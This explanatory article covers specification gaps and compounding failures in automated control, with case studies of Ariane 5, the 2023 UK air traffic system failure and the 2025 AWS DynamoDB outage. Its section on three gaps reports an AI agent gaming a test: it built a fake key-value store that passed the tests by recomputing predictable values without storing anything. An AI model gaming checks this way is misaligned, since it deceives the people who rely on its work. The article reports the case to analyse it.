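# Incomplete specification of operating environments and compounding failures in automated control

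## What it means to specify an environment in advance

An automated controller reads measurements of the world and acts on them without waiting for a person. Examples include autopilots, the protective relays on a power grid, the software that steers a robotaxi and the programs that move traffic between data centres. Engineers build each controller for a described set of conditions, such as how fast the vehicle will travel, which messages will arrive and how people nearby will behave, and check it against the same description before letting it run. Every such description leaves things out, partly on purpose, because a complete one would be as complex as the world. An omitted condition causes trouble when it occurs and affects the controller, and the trouble gets worse when other parts of the system build on the resulting error.

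Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, use four letters that keep the parts of this problem separate:

- R, the requirements: the recorded statement of what the system must bring about or avoid.
- M, the environment model: the conditions and mechanisms of the world that the designers wrote down or silently assumed. (The word has nothing to do with language models here.)
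- W, the real world: the conditions the system actually meets, including those nobody listed.
- P, the implementation: the code and configuration that go into service.

### A turnstile at a zoo

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) used a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo gate to answer the older question of how R, M and P have to fit together. The zoo has two requirements: nobody enters without paying, and anybody who has paid can enter. Both are about visitors, but the software has no direct contact with them. It receives one signal when a coin drops and another when somebody pushes the barrier, and it can send signals to lock or unlock the barrier. It has no sensor that detects a person walking through.

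So the designer has to use facts about the turnstile to connect what the software controls to what the zoo wants. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries never exceed pushes. A visitor cannot push a locked barrier. A hydraulic damper slows the mechanism, so at least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry that follows it, and at least 10 more before the next push. From these facts Jackson and Zave derive a rule the software can follow on its own, which is to lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds once the number of pushes equals the number of coins. Pushes then never exceed coins, and because entries never exceed pushes, nobody enters without paying. Their facts do not cover a second lock signal sent to a barrier that is already locked, which might break the mechanism or do nothing, so they forbid the software to send one.

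Write S for the specification, meaning the rule that the software must follow at its own inputs and outputs. The general condition is then

M, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means "entails": anybody who accepts M and S has to accept R as well. If P follows S, then M and P together deliver R. (Jackson and Zave wrote E, for environment, where M stands here.) R is a wish. M is a set of claims of fact, true or false regardless of what the software does, and Jackson and Zave insist on keeping the two in separate documents. Zave later wrote that where requirements are concerned the environment is not the most important thing but the only thing.

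Proving that M and S entail R does not show that M is true. Suppose the damper leaks oil, and a hurried visitor can now push again after 500 milliseconds. The software still locks the turnstile within 760 milliseconds, as S requires, and the proof still holds, but the visitor can enter the zoo without paying. In *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems*, Kang uses the same notation to describe this problem. When the environment changes from M to some M′, the old S may no longer entail R, and the designers need a new S′ that does, which for the turnstile would mean a shorter deadline. Kang proposes that engineers list the likely deviations at the start, alongside the requirements, but concedes that no practical system will withstand all of them.

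### Three gaps

Krentsel and colleagues, a group at Berkeley, focus mainly on software that AI agents write. Their running example is a key-value store, a program that saves a piece of data under a name and returns it on request. An agent assigned to make one faster produced a version that had about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test, but did not store the data. The test values came from a predictable sequence, so the new program kept only the starting number and recomputed each value when a test read it.

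Two things had gone wrong before the agent wrote any code. Nobody had recorded that a store must keep whatever its clients give it, because hardly anybody would think to. This was a requirement gap, a difference between the recorded requirements and what people actually want. The test data were also predictable where real data are not, which was a model gap, a difference between M and W. Fixing one would not have fixed the other. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish both from the evaluation gap, a violation of R under conditions that M admits, which checking failed to find. An ordinary missed bug is an evaluation gap, as when M admits a million inputs, the engineers test a thousand, and the fault occurs only on inputs they didn't test.

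They argue that engineers can certify only one of the three gaps as closed, the evaluation gap. Once R and M are fixed, whether P satisfies R in every case that M admits is a mathematical question, and a sound formal proof settles it if the proof-checking software is correct.

The model gap is hard to close because a certificate would have to cover what M omits, and reasoning inside M cannot establish anything about that. Engineers can enlarge M, but the same question then arises about the larger M. A formal description of W is also a model, so proofs about it leave the same problem. Engineers can instead test in the real world, but there are too many conditions to cover. Some, such as a regional outage, are too dangerous or expensive to stage, and others do not exist yet on the day of the test. Hardware, workloads and attackers also change, so an M that was adequate last year may not be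 now.

The requirement gap is hard to close because much of what people want is tacit. They can judge a piece of behaviour when they see it far more easily than they can state the rule behind the judgment. They also change their minds once they see the system in operation. A manager may realise that refunds need human approval only when an agent pays out its first four-figure one. Asking people to judge every possible case in advance would require a complete list of cases, which brings back the model gap. A program that predicts their judgments from past ones could match every recorded judgment and still be wrong about a new case.

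One exception, from Krentsel and colleagues, is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and only has to produce the correct sum modulo 256. R can state this property exactly, M can contain all 65,536 possible input pairs, and engineers can certify both gaps as closed. But the certificate covers only that property. If somebody also cares how the circuit behaves when it overheats, R and M both have to grow, and the gaps are open again.

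This argument concerns only whether anyone can certify that an environment model is complete. A model can contain everything that matters, and many ordinary machines run for decades on one that does, but nobody can demonstrate this from within the model. The argument also does not show how much a particular model omits, which depends a good deal on how hard people looked for omissions.

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives five reasons why the builders of robots and self-driving cars will always fail to anticipate something. People invent new objects after the system ships. Developers skip unlikely events to save time and money. Buyers take the product to places its developers never saw. Attackers look for what the developers did not prepare for. Conditions also combine, and thirty independent yes-or-no conditions make more than a billion combinations, too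 many to test one at a time. Carmakers limit the problem by stating the conditions under which an automated system should operate, called its operational design domain, but people have to write that list too and can leave things out.

Marron and colleagues want designers to prepare for unforeseen events by building in broad rules, such as slowing down when the system cannot interpret a situation. Such a rule is a fallback, meaning what the system does when it fails or judges that it has left its specified conditions. Fallbacks also depend on assumptions about the world. Slowing down is usually safe for a delivery cart in a factory yard, but less so for a car in the fast lane.

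### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, met the same difficulty decades earlier while trying to express common sense in logic, and named it the qualification problem. *Circumscription* includes the example of a rule that a person can use a boat to cross a river. If the boat is a rowboat, it must have oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and a listener will still think of another.

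McCarthy wanted a formal account of how people actually reason. He proposed circumscription, a rule that lets a reasoner suppose that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from the stated facts. In the puzzle where missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in one small boat, circumscription rules out using a bridge or a helicopter. One objection is that it also rules out oars, since the puzzle does not mention them. McCarthy answers this by restating the general rule to say that a boat can carry people across unless something prevents it, and the reasoner then supposes that nothing does.

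McCarthy calls such conclusions conjectures, and the word also fits an environment model, because every model M implicitly assumes that nothing outside it matters. Engineers cannot work without this assumption, but it can exclude ordinary, foreseeable conditions. In the Ariane 5 failure, it excluded the rocket's planned flight path.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a new European launcher, veered off its path less than 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to calculate the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside it as a backup. Their design was carried over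 almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4.

Part of the software aligned the instruments before launch. Its results were meaningful only before lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This made sense on Ariane 4 because, if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, the crew could restart quickly instead of waiting 45 minutes or more for a fresh alignment. They used this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

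The function computed a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4 did. The value exceeded the limit, the conversion failed, and the computer raised an exception, the standard signal that a program cannot complete an operation.

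The assumption that horizontal bias would stay well within the 16-bit limit during the first 40 seconds of flight was true for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of a conversion error and protected four of them. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the processor's workload under a target of 80 per cent, reasoning that each was either physically limited or had a large margin. The board found no evidence that anybody had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. It also found that the project partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification.

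The failures that followed took under three seconds. The backup unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. This is called a common-mode failure, in which redundant parts fail together because they share a design or an assumption. If two units each fail independently on one flight in a thousand, both fail on the same flight once in a million flights. But a second unit running the same code on the same input gives no protection against a software fault that stops the first, because the fault stops both.

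The active unit then put diagnostic data on the line that normally carried attitude readings. The main computer processed this as flight data, computed a large correction for a deviation that had not happened, and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the oncoming air, the boosters tore loose, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

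In the four letters, P was the reused software, and M contained the flight path of Ariane 4, although nobody had written it there. The software was fine under that M, so even a perfect evaluator working only with what M admitted would have passed it. W contained a different flight path, so this was a model gap. There was also a requirement gap. The specification required any exception to shut the processor down. That makes sense if exceptions come from random hardware faults, because the other unit is then almost certainly healthy, and the board found that the Ariane programme thought about failure this way. Here both processors were healthy until the rule shut them down. The mission needed a unit that kept sending its best estimate, which the board later recommended.

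The board held that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals for the Ariane 5 flight path would have exposed the fault. Simulations run after the accident with the recorded trajectory reproduced it faithfully. The project had run many full-flight simulations before launch, but with software simulating the inertial units. It had first planned to include the real units but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because the test signals could not match their precision and partly because the units were considered already qualified. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but still thought the decision was wrong. No one can certify that a model fully matches the real environment, but that does not explain this accident, because one well-chosen test would have found the mismatch.

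### Would a written contract have saved the rocket?

The obvious remedy is to write such assumptions down next to the code that depends on them, and programmers have a standard form for this, called a contract. A contract is an agreement between a routine (a named piece of code that other code calls) and its callers. The precondition is what the caller must ensure before the call, and the postcondition is what the routine's author guarantees afterwards. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach.

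An assume-guarantee contract applies the same idea to whole components instead of routines. It is a pair (A, G), meaning that if the surroundings satisfy A, the component delivers G. To join two components, an engineer has to show that what one guarantees implies what the other assumes. Jackson and Zave's condition has the same form, with M as A and R as G. For the conversion that failed on Ariane 5, ignoring any scaling of the number, A would require the horizontal bias to lie between −32,768 and 32,767, and G would be that the resulting integer equals the input after rounding. Ariane 4's trajectory ensured that A held, but Ariane 5's did not.

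Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel around contracts, holds that a component's developer has no obligation if the precondition A fails. His interviewer in Artima's *Failure, Preconditions, and Reuse* would rather have a defined exception for every broken precondition, so that the behaviour is never left open. Ariane 5 is a difficult case for the interviewer's view, because the response to the exception was fully defined and was to shut down.

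Seven months after the Ariane 5 crash, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that the real fault was reuse without a specification. They wrote that the 16-bit limit appeared in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. They proposed a precondition requiring horizontal bias to be no greater than a stated maximum, and thought it would probably have saved the rocket. Tests might have revealed the violation. They conceded that the team would probably have turned off such checks in flight for speed, and they relied mainly on reviewers. They argued that any competent quality team would have checked every call against its precondition and seen that Ariane 5 violated this one.

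Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, disputed each step on which that hope depended. The developers thought an overflow so improbable that they might never have written the precondition. They might also have written it wrongly, as Jézéquel and Meyer had. Their version takes an integer as its input, but the failure happened in the conversion from floating point to integer, before their check would have run. It also has no lower bound, so a large negative value would pass. The subcontractor's reviewers may not have had the expertise to judge how the whole rocket would fly. They also lacked the figures, because all the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the specification, and a reviewer with a long list of assertions to check was unlikely to reopen that decision. Testing would have had the same problem, because a check on horizontal bias never fires if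 nobody feeds in the Ariane 5 flight path. Garlington thought the integrated test that the board described would have caught the fault without any contracts.

Leaving the check on in flight would have changed nothing, because a violated precondition raises an exception, and any exception shut the unit down.

Jézéquel's reply conceded most of the disputed points. He wrote that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary, but that a component's specification had to be checked before the component was reused in a new setting. Dewar, a strong advocate of Ada, the language of the inertial software, had already complained that a sound point about clear interfaces was turning into an advertisement for Eiffel. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld (1998) agreed with Garlington's reasoning but moved back towards Jézéquel and Meyer on practice. Ladkin classed the accident as a requirements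 error, which no choice of programming language addresses directly. But a language that forced programmers to write "no handler" wherever they left a conversion unprotected would at least have shown the decision to the safety examiners, though they might still have missed it.

Garlington seems to have the stronger argument about this rocket. A precondition states what the code needs from its environment, but somebody still has to compare it with the actual environment, and the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory data needed for that comparison out of the unit's specification. But a sentence in the board's report supports the other side. The unit's specification listed no operating restrictions, and the board believed that declaring them, which it wanted to make mandatory for every mission-critical device, would have revealed the mismatch with the new trajectory. Such a declaration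 is effectively a contract, and it could be written in a document as well as in Eiffel code, provided that somebody with the flight path had to read it.

### Four ways an error grows

One failed conversion destroyed a rocket, even though the function that contained it had no purpose after lift-off. An error compounds when it grows because later steps or other components build on it. This can happen in four ways that call for different defences.

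Errors can accumulate over steps. An inertial unit calculates position by integrating acceleration twice, so a constant acceleration error of one thousandth of a metre per second squared puts the position off by about 180 metres after ten minutes, even if nothing is broken. In a task made of separate steps, if each step independently goes wrong with probability ε, the chance of completing n steps without error is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 per cent, a 100-step task finishes without error about 37 per cent of the time. More reliable steps, shorter tasks and occasional outside corrections, such as a satellite position fix, all help.

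An error needs to occur only once to propagate down a chain of components. One component passes a bad output to the next, which treats it as valid, and the error often changes form along the way. On Ariane 5, an out-of-range number halted a processor, which led to a false attitude reading, then a nozzle command, and finally a force that the structure could not bear. The main computer and the nozzles worked correctly throughout. The place to stop such an error is the interface between components, where the receiving component can check whether its input is plausible before acting on it.

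In a feedback loop, a system's output affects its later input. If each pass through the loop multiplies an error by a factor g, then after n passes the error is gⁿ times its original size. After 50 passes, the error is about 0.5% of its original size if g = 0.9, and 117 times its original size if g = 1.1. Most controllers depend on feedback that shrinks errors. When a rocket drifts, for example, its sensors detect the drift and its nozzles correct it. Flight 501 lost this correction when both inertial units stopped, because no measurement of the real turn was available to cancel the false one. A loop that shrinks errors can also start to amplify them without any part failing, if a delay gets longer or a load changes.

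Finally, many units can make the same demand at once. Suppose 10,000 devices each contact a server once a minute at random moments, so that it receives about 167 requests a second. If they all reconnect in the same second after a brief interruption, it receives 10,000 requests in that second. This differs from a common-mode failure, in which redundant parts fail at the same time, because every device works as designed and the harm comes from their combined demand. When the overloaded server goes down and its traffic moves to another server, the compounding becomes a cascade, meaning that it spreads from one component or controller to others. Even a thorough test of one device will not reveal the problem, because it depends on what the other 9,999 are doing, and an environment model for a single device has no obvious place to record that.

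## The 2023 UK air traffic failure: six conditions in one flight plan

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for British aviation, one valid flight plan shut down the system that processes flight plans for most of the UK's airspace. NATS, the company that runs the country's air traffic control, had a main system and a backup. Both stopped within 20 seconds because they ran the same software, a common-mode failure like the one on Ariane 5. The software had passed a large test programme and processed about 15 million flight plans in five years without failing this way.

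### How the software chose the wrong DVL

An airline describes a route as a series of waypoints, which are named positions, and airways, the fixed routes between them. Flight plans for European airspace go to Eurocontrol, the agency that coordinates air traffic across the continent. Eurocontrol keeps the route as filed, adds a second list with many more of the waypoints along it, and sends both to the countries concerned. At NATS, a system called FPRSA-R finds the UK part of the route and converts it for an older system, NAS, which supplies flight data to controllers' workstations.

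The flight plan that caused the failure was for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris. NATS printed both lists in its final report, and the longer one contains two waypoints called DVL. They are Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in northern France, about 4,000 nautical miles apart. Duplicate names are common, and waypoints that share one need only be far apart under international standards.

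FPRSA-R began with the longer list, where it correctly identified APSOV as the entry point to UK airspace and SITET as the exit point. It then searched the filed route for both names and found APSOV but not SITET, because the airline had written only that the aircraft would follow airway UN859 from waypoint GWC to waypoint LGL, without naming the points in between. A plan does not have to name its exit point, so the software had a method for this case. It took the waypoint after SITET in the longer list and searched the filed route for it, working backwards from the end.

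The next waypoint, ETRAT, was also missing from the filed route. The one after it was Deauville, whose code is DVL. The filed route did not include Deauville, but it did include Devil's Lake, which has the same code, and the software accepted the match. This put the flight's exit from the UK before its entry. The software could not extract a route between those two points, so it raised a critical exception. If Deauville had had a different code, the search would have moved on to LGL, which is in both lists, and ended correctly.

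NATS's investigators found that a plan needed at least six attributes to cause this:

1. The route contains two waypoints with the same name.
2. Both are outside UK airspace, one before the UK and one after it.
3. One of them is close enough to the UK exit point for the search to reach it.
4. The earlier one appears in the filed route.
5. The later one does not appear in the filed route.
6. The UK exit point does not appear in the filed route either.

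Without any one of these, FPRSA-R would have processed the plan normally.

### From one plan to 700,000 passengers

After the exception, FPRSA-R disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode so that no doubtful data could reach a controller. The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feed. It took over, received the same plan and stopped the same way.

Controllers could keep working because NAS always holds the next four hours of flight data. But stored data go out of date as flights change times, speeds and routes, and staff now had to type in the changes. FPRSA-R handled 700 to 800 plans an hour at busy times, but the seven manual terminals could handle only about 60. NATS therefore began restricting traffic well before the stored data ran out, allowing 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00.

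Meanwhile the engineers could not find the cause. A message switch feeds plans to FPRSA-R and removes each one from its queue only when FPRSA-R acknowledges it. FPRSA-R had stopped before acknowledging this plan, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue, and the switch sent it again every time the engineers restored the connection. They had set up a second queue to hold messages back, but it held only new ones. They believed the switch was sending nothing, so they ruled out a single bad plan as the cause and looked for more complex faults inside FPRSA-R. The system's simple log entry gave the time of the failure but did not identify the plan.

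The engineers on duty restarted the software at 08:59, 27 minutes after the failure. A specialist on call tried to help remotely, then drove in, arriving at 11:47. NATS contacted its own design expert at 11:53 and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, at 12:39, seven minutes after the four hours of stored data had run out. Frequentis had built both the switch and FPRSA-R and knew how they interacted. By 12:58 the company was directing staff to move the plan out of the queue, although nobody yet knew why the plan was harmful. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last restriction at 18:03.

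By then aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS, appointed an independent panel to examine the failure. In the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the panel estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 had delays of more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some did not complete their journeys until the following weekend. The panel thought the total cost was probably between £75 million and £100 million. NATS found no safety incident resulting from the failure, so the fallback did protect safety, as its designers intended.

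### A step missed in coding

The formal requirement was for FPRSA-R to calculate the UK part of a route from its entry and exit points. NATS described how to do this in a separate guide, which it wrote because the previous system's documentation was too vague. The guide specified that the search for an exit must not go back past the entry, which was the logic this plan needed. But NATS never fully turned the guide's individual steps into formal requirements. Frequentis derived its own detailed requirements from the guide, and its programmers then missed the step that limited the exit search. The company told the panel that the coding had been more complex than it expected.

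The original fault was an evaluation gap, because the program violated R under conditions that M allowed and testing did not find the violation. The requirement NATS recorded covered this flight, which had a valid plan, a UK entry and a UK exit. The environment model covered it too, because the guide dealt with duplicate names. The step missing from the formal requirements was part of S, the rule for the software itself, so its absence was not a requirement gap. The omission probably made the fault harder to find, because a tester working through the formal requirements would not have seen this step.

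NATS fairly called the combination of attributes extremely difficult to predict, but the relevant rule was already in the guide, and one test of that rule would have exposed the omission without anyone having to foresee a flight over Devil's Lake and Deauville. The CAA panel made a similar criticism, saying it had expected Frequentis to test this part of the design specification and NATS to check the result when accepting the software.

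The requirements for responding to the exception were also incomplete. The system's designers wanted it to stop rather than pass a doubtful route to a controller. Airlines and passengers also needed it to keep processing other flight plans, and the panel concluded that the design should have been able to quarantine a bad plan. NATS replied that the exception occurred before the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue, and that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were affected. Frequentis added that later messages amend earlier ones, so losing a plan could corrupt its updates.

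A test in June 2024 weakened this defence. A NATS engineer recreated the original 2018 system in a simulator and gave it the French Bee plan. The 2018 software also lacked the search step, but a separate check rejected the plan because its exit came before its entry. The system sent the plan to staff for manual processing and carried on with the others. Frequentis had lost this check in 2021, when it rewrote much of the route-matching code for a change to Scottish upper airspace, and NATS had never known that the check existed. The system would therefore have set aside a plan of this kind during its first few years in service.

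Like Ariane 5's backup, this one was designed on the assumption that failures would mainly come from hardware. Both companies said that covering hardware failures was its main purpose. Frequentis agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving data that had just caused the main system to stop.

A software change on the night of 18 September 2023 stopped the search from going back past the entry point. The change fixed only this fault, and the CAA later promised to ensure that FPRSA-R could keep running after flight-plan errors that nobody had specified. The CAA's *Addendum* (2026) lists all 34 of the panel's recommendations as either complete or part of continuing practice.

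### Testing combinations

NATS defended its test programme by arguing that nobody can test every combination of circumstances. Combinatorial testing, also called t-way testing, avoids the need to test them all. The tester lists the attributes an input can have and chooses a number t. A program then builds a set of tests in which, for any t attributes, every combination of their values occurs at least once.

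Suppose that 20 yes-or-no attributes describe a flight plan, giving 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 complete combinations. There are 190 ways to choose two attributes, each with four combinations of values, which makes 760 value pairs. There are 38,760 ways to choose six attributes, each with 64 combinations of values, which makes 2,480,640 six-way combinations. This is more than the number of complete combinations, but a single test sets all 20 attributes, so it covers 190 value pairs and 38,760 six-way combinations.

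Eight tests are enough to cover all 760 pairs. Each attribute is yes in its own set of four tests and no in the other four, and every set includes test 1. There are 35 such sets, more than enough for 20 attributes. Any two attributes are both yes in test 1. Their sets differ but have the same size, so each attribute is yes in some test where the other is no. Because the two sets share test 1, they cover at most seven tests, which leaves at least one where both attributes are no.

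Six-way coverage needs more tests, but still far fewer than a million. If a computer picks the 20 values at random, each test has a 1 in 64 chance of including a given six-way combination. After 1,000 random tests, an average of about 0.4 of the 2,480,640 six-way combinations would still be missing. Because that average is below one, some set of 1,000 tests must cover them all. A purpose-built set can be smaller.

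Real traffic is a much less efficient source of tests than the random generation just described, because it repeats ordinary combinations and rarely produces unusual ones. NATS ran more than 400,000 test flight plans through the 2021 software before accepting it. Some had other arrangements of duplicate waypoints, but none had all six attributes. A given set of six would appear in about 16 of every 1,000 random tests.

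The right choice of t depends on how many conditions must combine to cause real failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a NASA scientific data system and compared them with earlier studies. In one of these, on medical device recalls, 109 cases had enough detail to judge. Testing all pairs would have detected 97 per cent of the flaws in those cases, and the most complex failure involved four conditions. In a study of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the documented failures, and none required more than six. Kuhn and his co-authors also classed the Ariane 5 failure as having a single condition, a horizontal velocity higher than that of earlier rockets.

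They concluded that covering all combinations of four to six values could come close to exhaustive testing for similar software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, by Kuhn's group at NIST, the US standards agency, calls this pattern the interaction rule and warns that the method cannot guarantee finding every defect. The evidence also includes only failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed. A fault that needed nine conditions to trigger it would seldom cause a failure and might never reach a database of bug reports. More than two-thirds of the medical recalls had too little detail to count the conditions.

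The UK failure, with six conditions, is at the top of the range that these studies found, but the count depends partly on how one describes the input. NATS's six attributes are not independent. Most are meaningful only if the route contains a duplicate name, so a test generator has to exclude the impossible combinations. One could also describe the whole fault as a single condition: the first name beyond the UK exit that also appears in the filed route belongs to a waypoint before the UK entry. A tester who listed that attribute would find the fault at t = 1. But the method combines only the attributes that somebody has thought of, so a tester whose list did not mention duplicate names would find the fault only by chance, whatever the value of t.

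Six-way combinatorial testing would probably have caught the fault that caused the shutdown. The guide covered duplicate waypoints, and the 2021 tests already varied them, so a careful tester could have listed where each duplicate was and which points the filed route named. A six-way test set built from that list would have included the flight plan that caused the failure, and testers would have noticed the shutdown without having to calculate the correct route separately. The tests would not have exposed the loop in which the switch kept resending the plan, because that depended on the order of events across two systems. Kuhn and colleagues note that the method may be less effective for software of that kind.

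### What 15 million clean flight plans prove

NATS and Frequentis told the panel that nobody could reasonably have found the fault before the system went into service, and NATS cited the 15 million plans processed without the fault appearing. A record like this limits how frequent failures can plausibly be. If each plan independently has the same probability p of stopping the system, the chance of n plans in a row without a stop is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. After n plans without a stop, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

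For 15 million plans, the bound is one stop in every 5 million plans. FPRSA-R processed about 8,200 plans a day on average, so a fault that stopped it about every 600 days would still be compatible with the record. When traffic is steady, this interval is always a third of the length of the record. Even if the 400,000 test plans had been a fair sample of real traffic, they could not have ruled out a stop every 16 days.

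The 15 million also include plans that an earlier version of the software processed. The version that failed dated from 2021, so it had run without a shutdown for between 20 and 32 months, and the bound for that version allows a stop as often as every 200 to 325 days. In its preliminary report, NATS (2023) reasoned that no such plan could ever have been filed before, because the main and backup systems had never both failed. That does not follow for the years before the rewrite, when the old check would have passed such a plan to staff without stopping either system. NATS later maintained that no such plan had arrived in those years, but the lack of a shutdown cannot support that claim.

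The calculation also treats each plan as an independent trial, but airlines file much the same routes every day, and a thousand near-copies of one plan test little more than the first did. It also assumes that future plans will come from the same mix as past ones. The French Bee flight had operated before without trouble, on slightly different tracks. A new route or a change in airspace rules can make a rare combination common, and the bound does not apply to the new mix.

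Testing cannot feasibly verify much stricter targets, even if all these assumptions hold. A common target for the most critical functions on an aircraft is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as engineers fix bugs, still require too much testing.

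They also rejected separately written versions of a program as a solution. This approach depends on the versions failing independently, but programmers working on the same difficult problem may make the same mistakes. An experiment to rule out shared mistakes would have to measure joint failures about as rare as the target allows.

This affects how much improvement in reliability NATS could claim for a backup with different software, which the CAA panel asked it to review. NATS already uses different software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but not for flight plans, where it considers the cost too high. A separately written backup might well have processed the French Bee plan, but it might also have had the same omission if its programmers had worked from the same guide and found the same step hard to code. Nobody could have reliably estimated the improvement in advance.

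Littlewood argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

FPRSA-R can stop without endangering an aircraft, so even a modest reliability figure is useful for planning. Five years without a shutdown could not rule out a rate of one every 20 months, and NATS's manual fallback could handle less than a tenth of normal traffic. NATS estimated that raising this to 80 per cent would take about 200 more staff and £10.75 million a year, and the panel agreed that the expansion was not justified. The 2018 software could already set aside a single bad flight plan, which would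 presumably have cost far less.

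## The 2025 Amazon cloud outage: a check that went out of date

Combinatorial testing varies the contents of an input, but some faults depend on the order in which separate programs act. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, such a fault erased the network address of a database at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the leading cloud provider. The database served AWS's largest region, a group of data centres in Northern Virginia. According to Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of other sites and apps failed. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen.

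### One planner and three enactors

Many other AWS services depend on the database, DynamoDB. To reach it, a program looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical address of a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests over many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region and changes the list constantly, so software maintains the DNS records. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes this software. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained more of it in a conference talk that December, and Kazuya published a transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

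A program called the planner monitors load and health, and regularly writes a plan listing the load balancers and the share of traffic each should get. Programs called enactors copy the plan into Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three enactors do the same work independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails. Before writing, an enactor must take a lock, a marker that only one of them can hold at a time. If the lock is taken, the enactor waits and tries again. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the enactors have to work when DynamoDB is down, so their engineers built the lock from a DNS record.

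An enactor builds a complete new set of records beside the live set and then switches the public name to point to the new one. The enactors keep recent sets so operators can undo a bad plan by switching back, but they delete very old sets because Route 53 might otherwise run out of room.

DynamoDB has several public names, each with its own lock, and an enactor updates them in turn. It checks that its plan is newer than the one in force, but only once, before it starts. The events of 19 October went as follows, using plan numbers from Howard's illustration:

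1. Enactor A picks up plan 110. The check passes, because 110 is newer than the plan in force.
2. A loses the contest for a lock several times in a row and waits longer each time. The planner keeps producing new plans.
3. Enactor B picks up plan 145 and quickly applies it to every name.
4. B starts its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 145.
5. A finally gets the lock for DynamoDB's main name in the region and writes plan 110 over plan 145. It does not repeat the check.
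6. B's clean-up deletes plan 110, which is now live. At 11:48 PM the name has no addresses left.
7. The enactors try to install newer plans. Each update must also save the current plan as a rollback copy, in a single transaction that either succeeds or fails as a whole. There is no current plan to save, so every update fails.

The lock worked correctly throughout. It prevented two enactors from writing to the same name at once, but it did not cover the whole period from A's check to A's write. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program acts on a condition that was true when checked but has since changed.

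Howard said the engineers had considered that an older plan might briefly replace a newer one, but thought this harmless because the next update would correct it. They had not imagined that the older plan might be old enough for the clean-up to delete. The outage would still have been short if the enactors could have installed the next plan, but the rollback rule prevented this. In Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), Lorin Hochstein counts five mechanisms that combined to cause the failure: the multiple enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the transaction and the rollback copy. Engineers had added all five to make the system more reliable.

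The repair was simple but took time to find. The response team first worked on a smaller network fault that had started within the same minute, according to an interview with Howard, one of the responders, in *How AWS deals with a major outage* (Gergely, 2025). One alarm pointed directly to the cause, but hundreds of others were going off, and Howard said it took 15 minutes to sort through them. Many of the repair tools also relied on the enactors. By 2:25 AM the engineers had stopped the automation, deleted the broken pointer and made a new one to a saved set of records.

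### Checking every order of events

Howard said that a unit test might run a million times without producing this sequence. Model checking searches for such sequences systematically. An engineer writes a small model of the system, and a program called a model checker explores everything the model can do.

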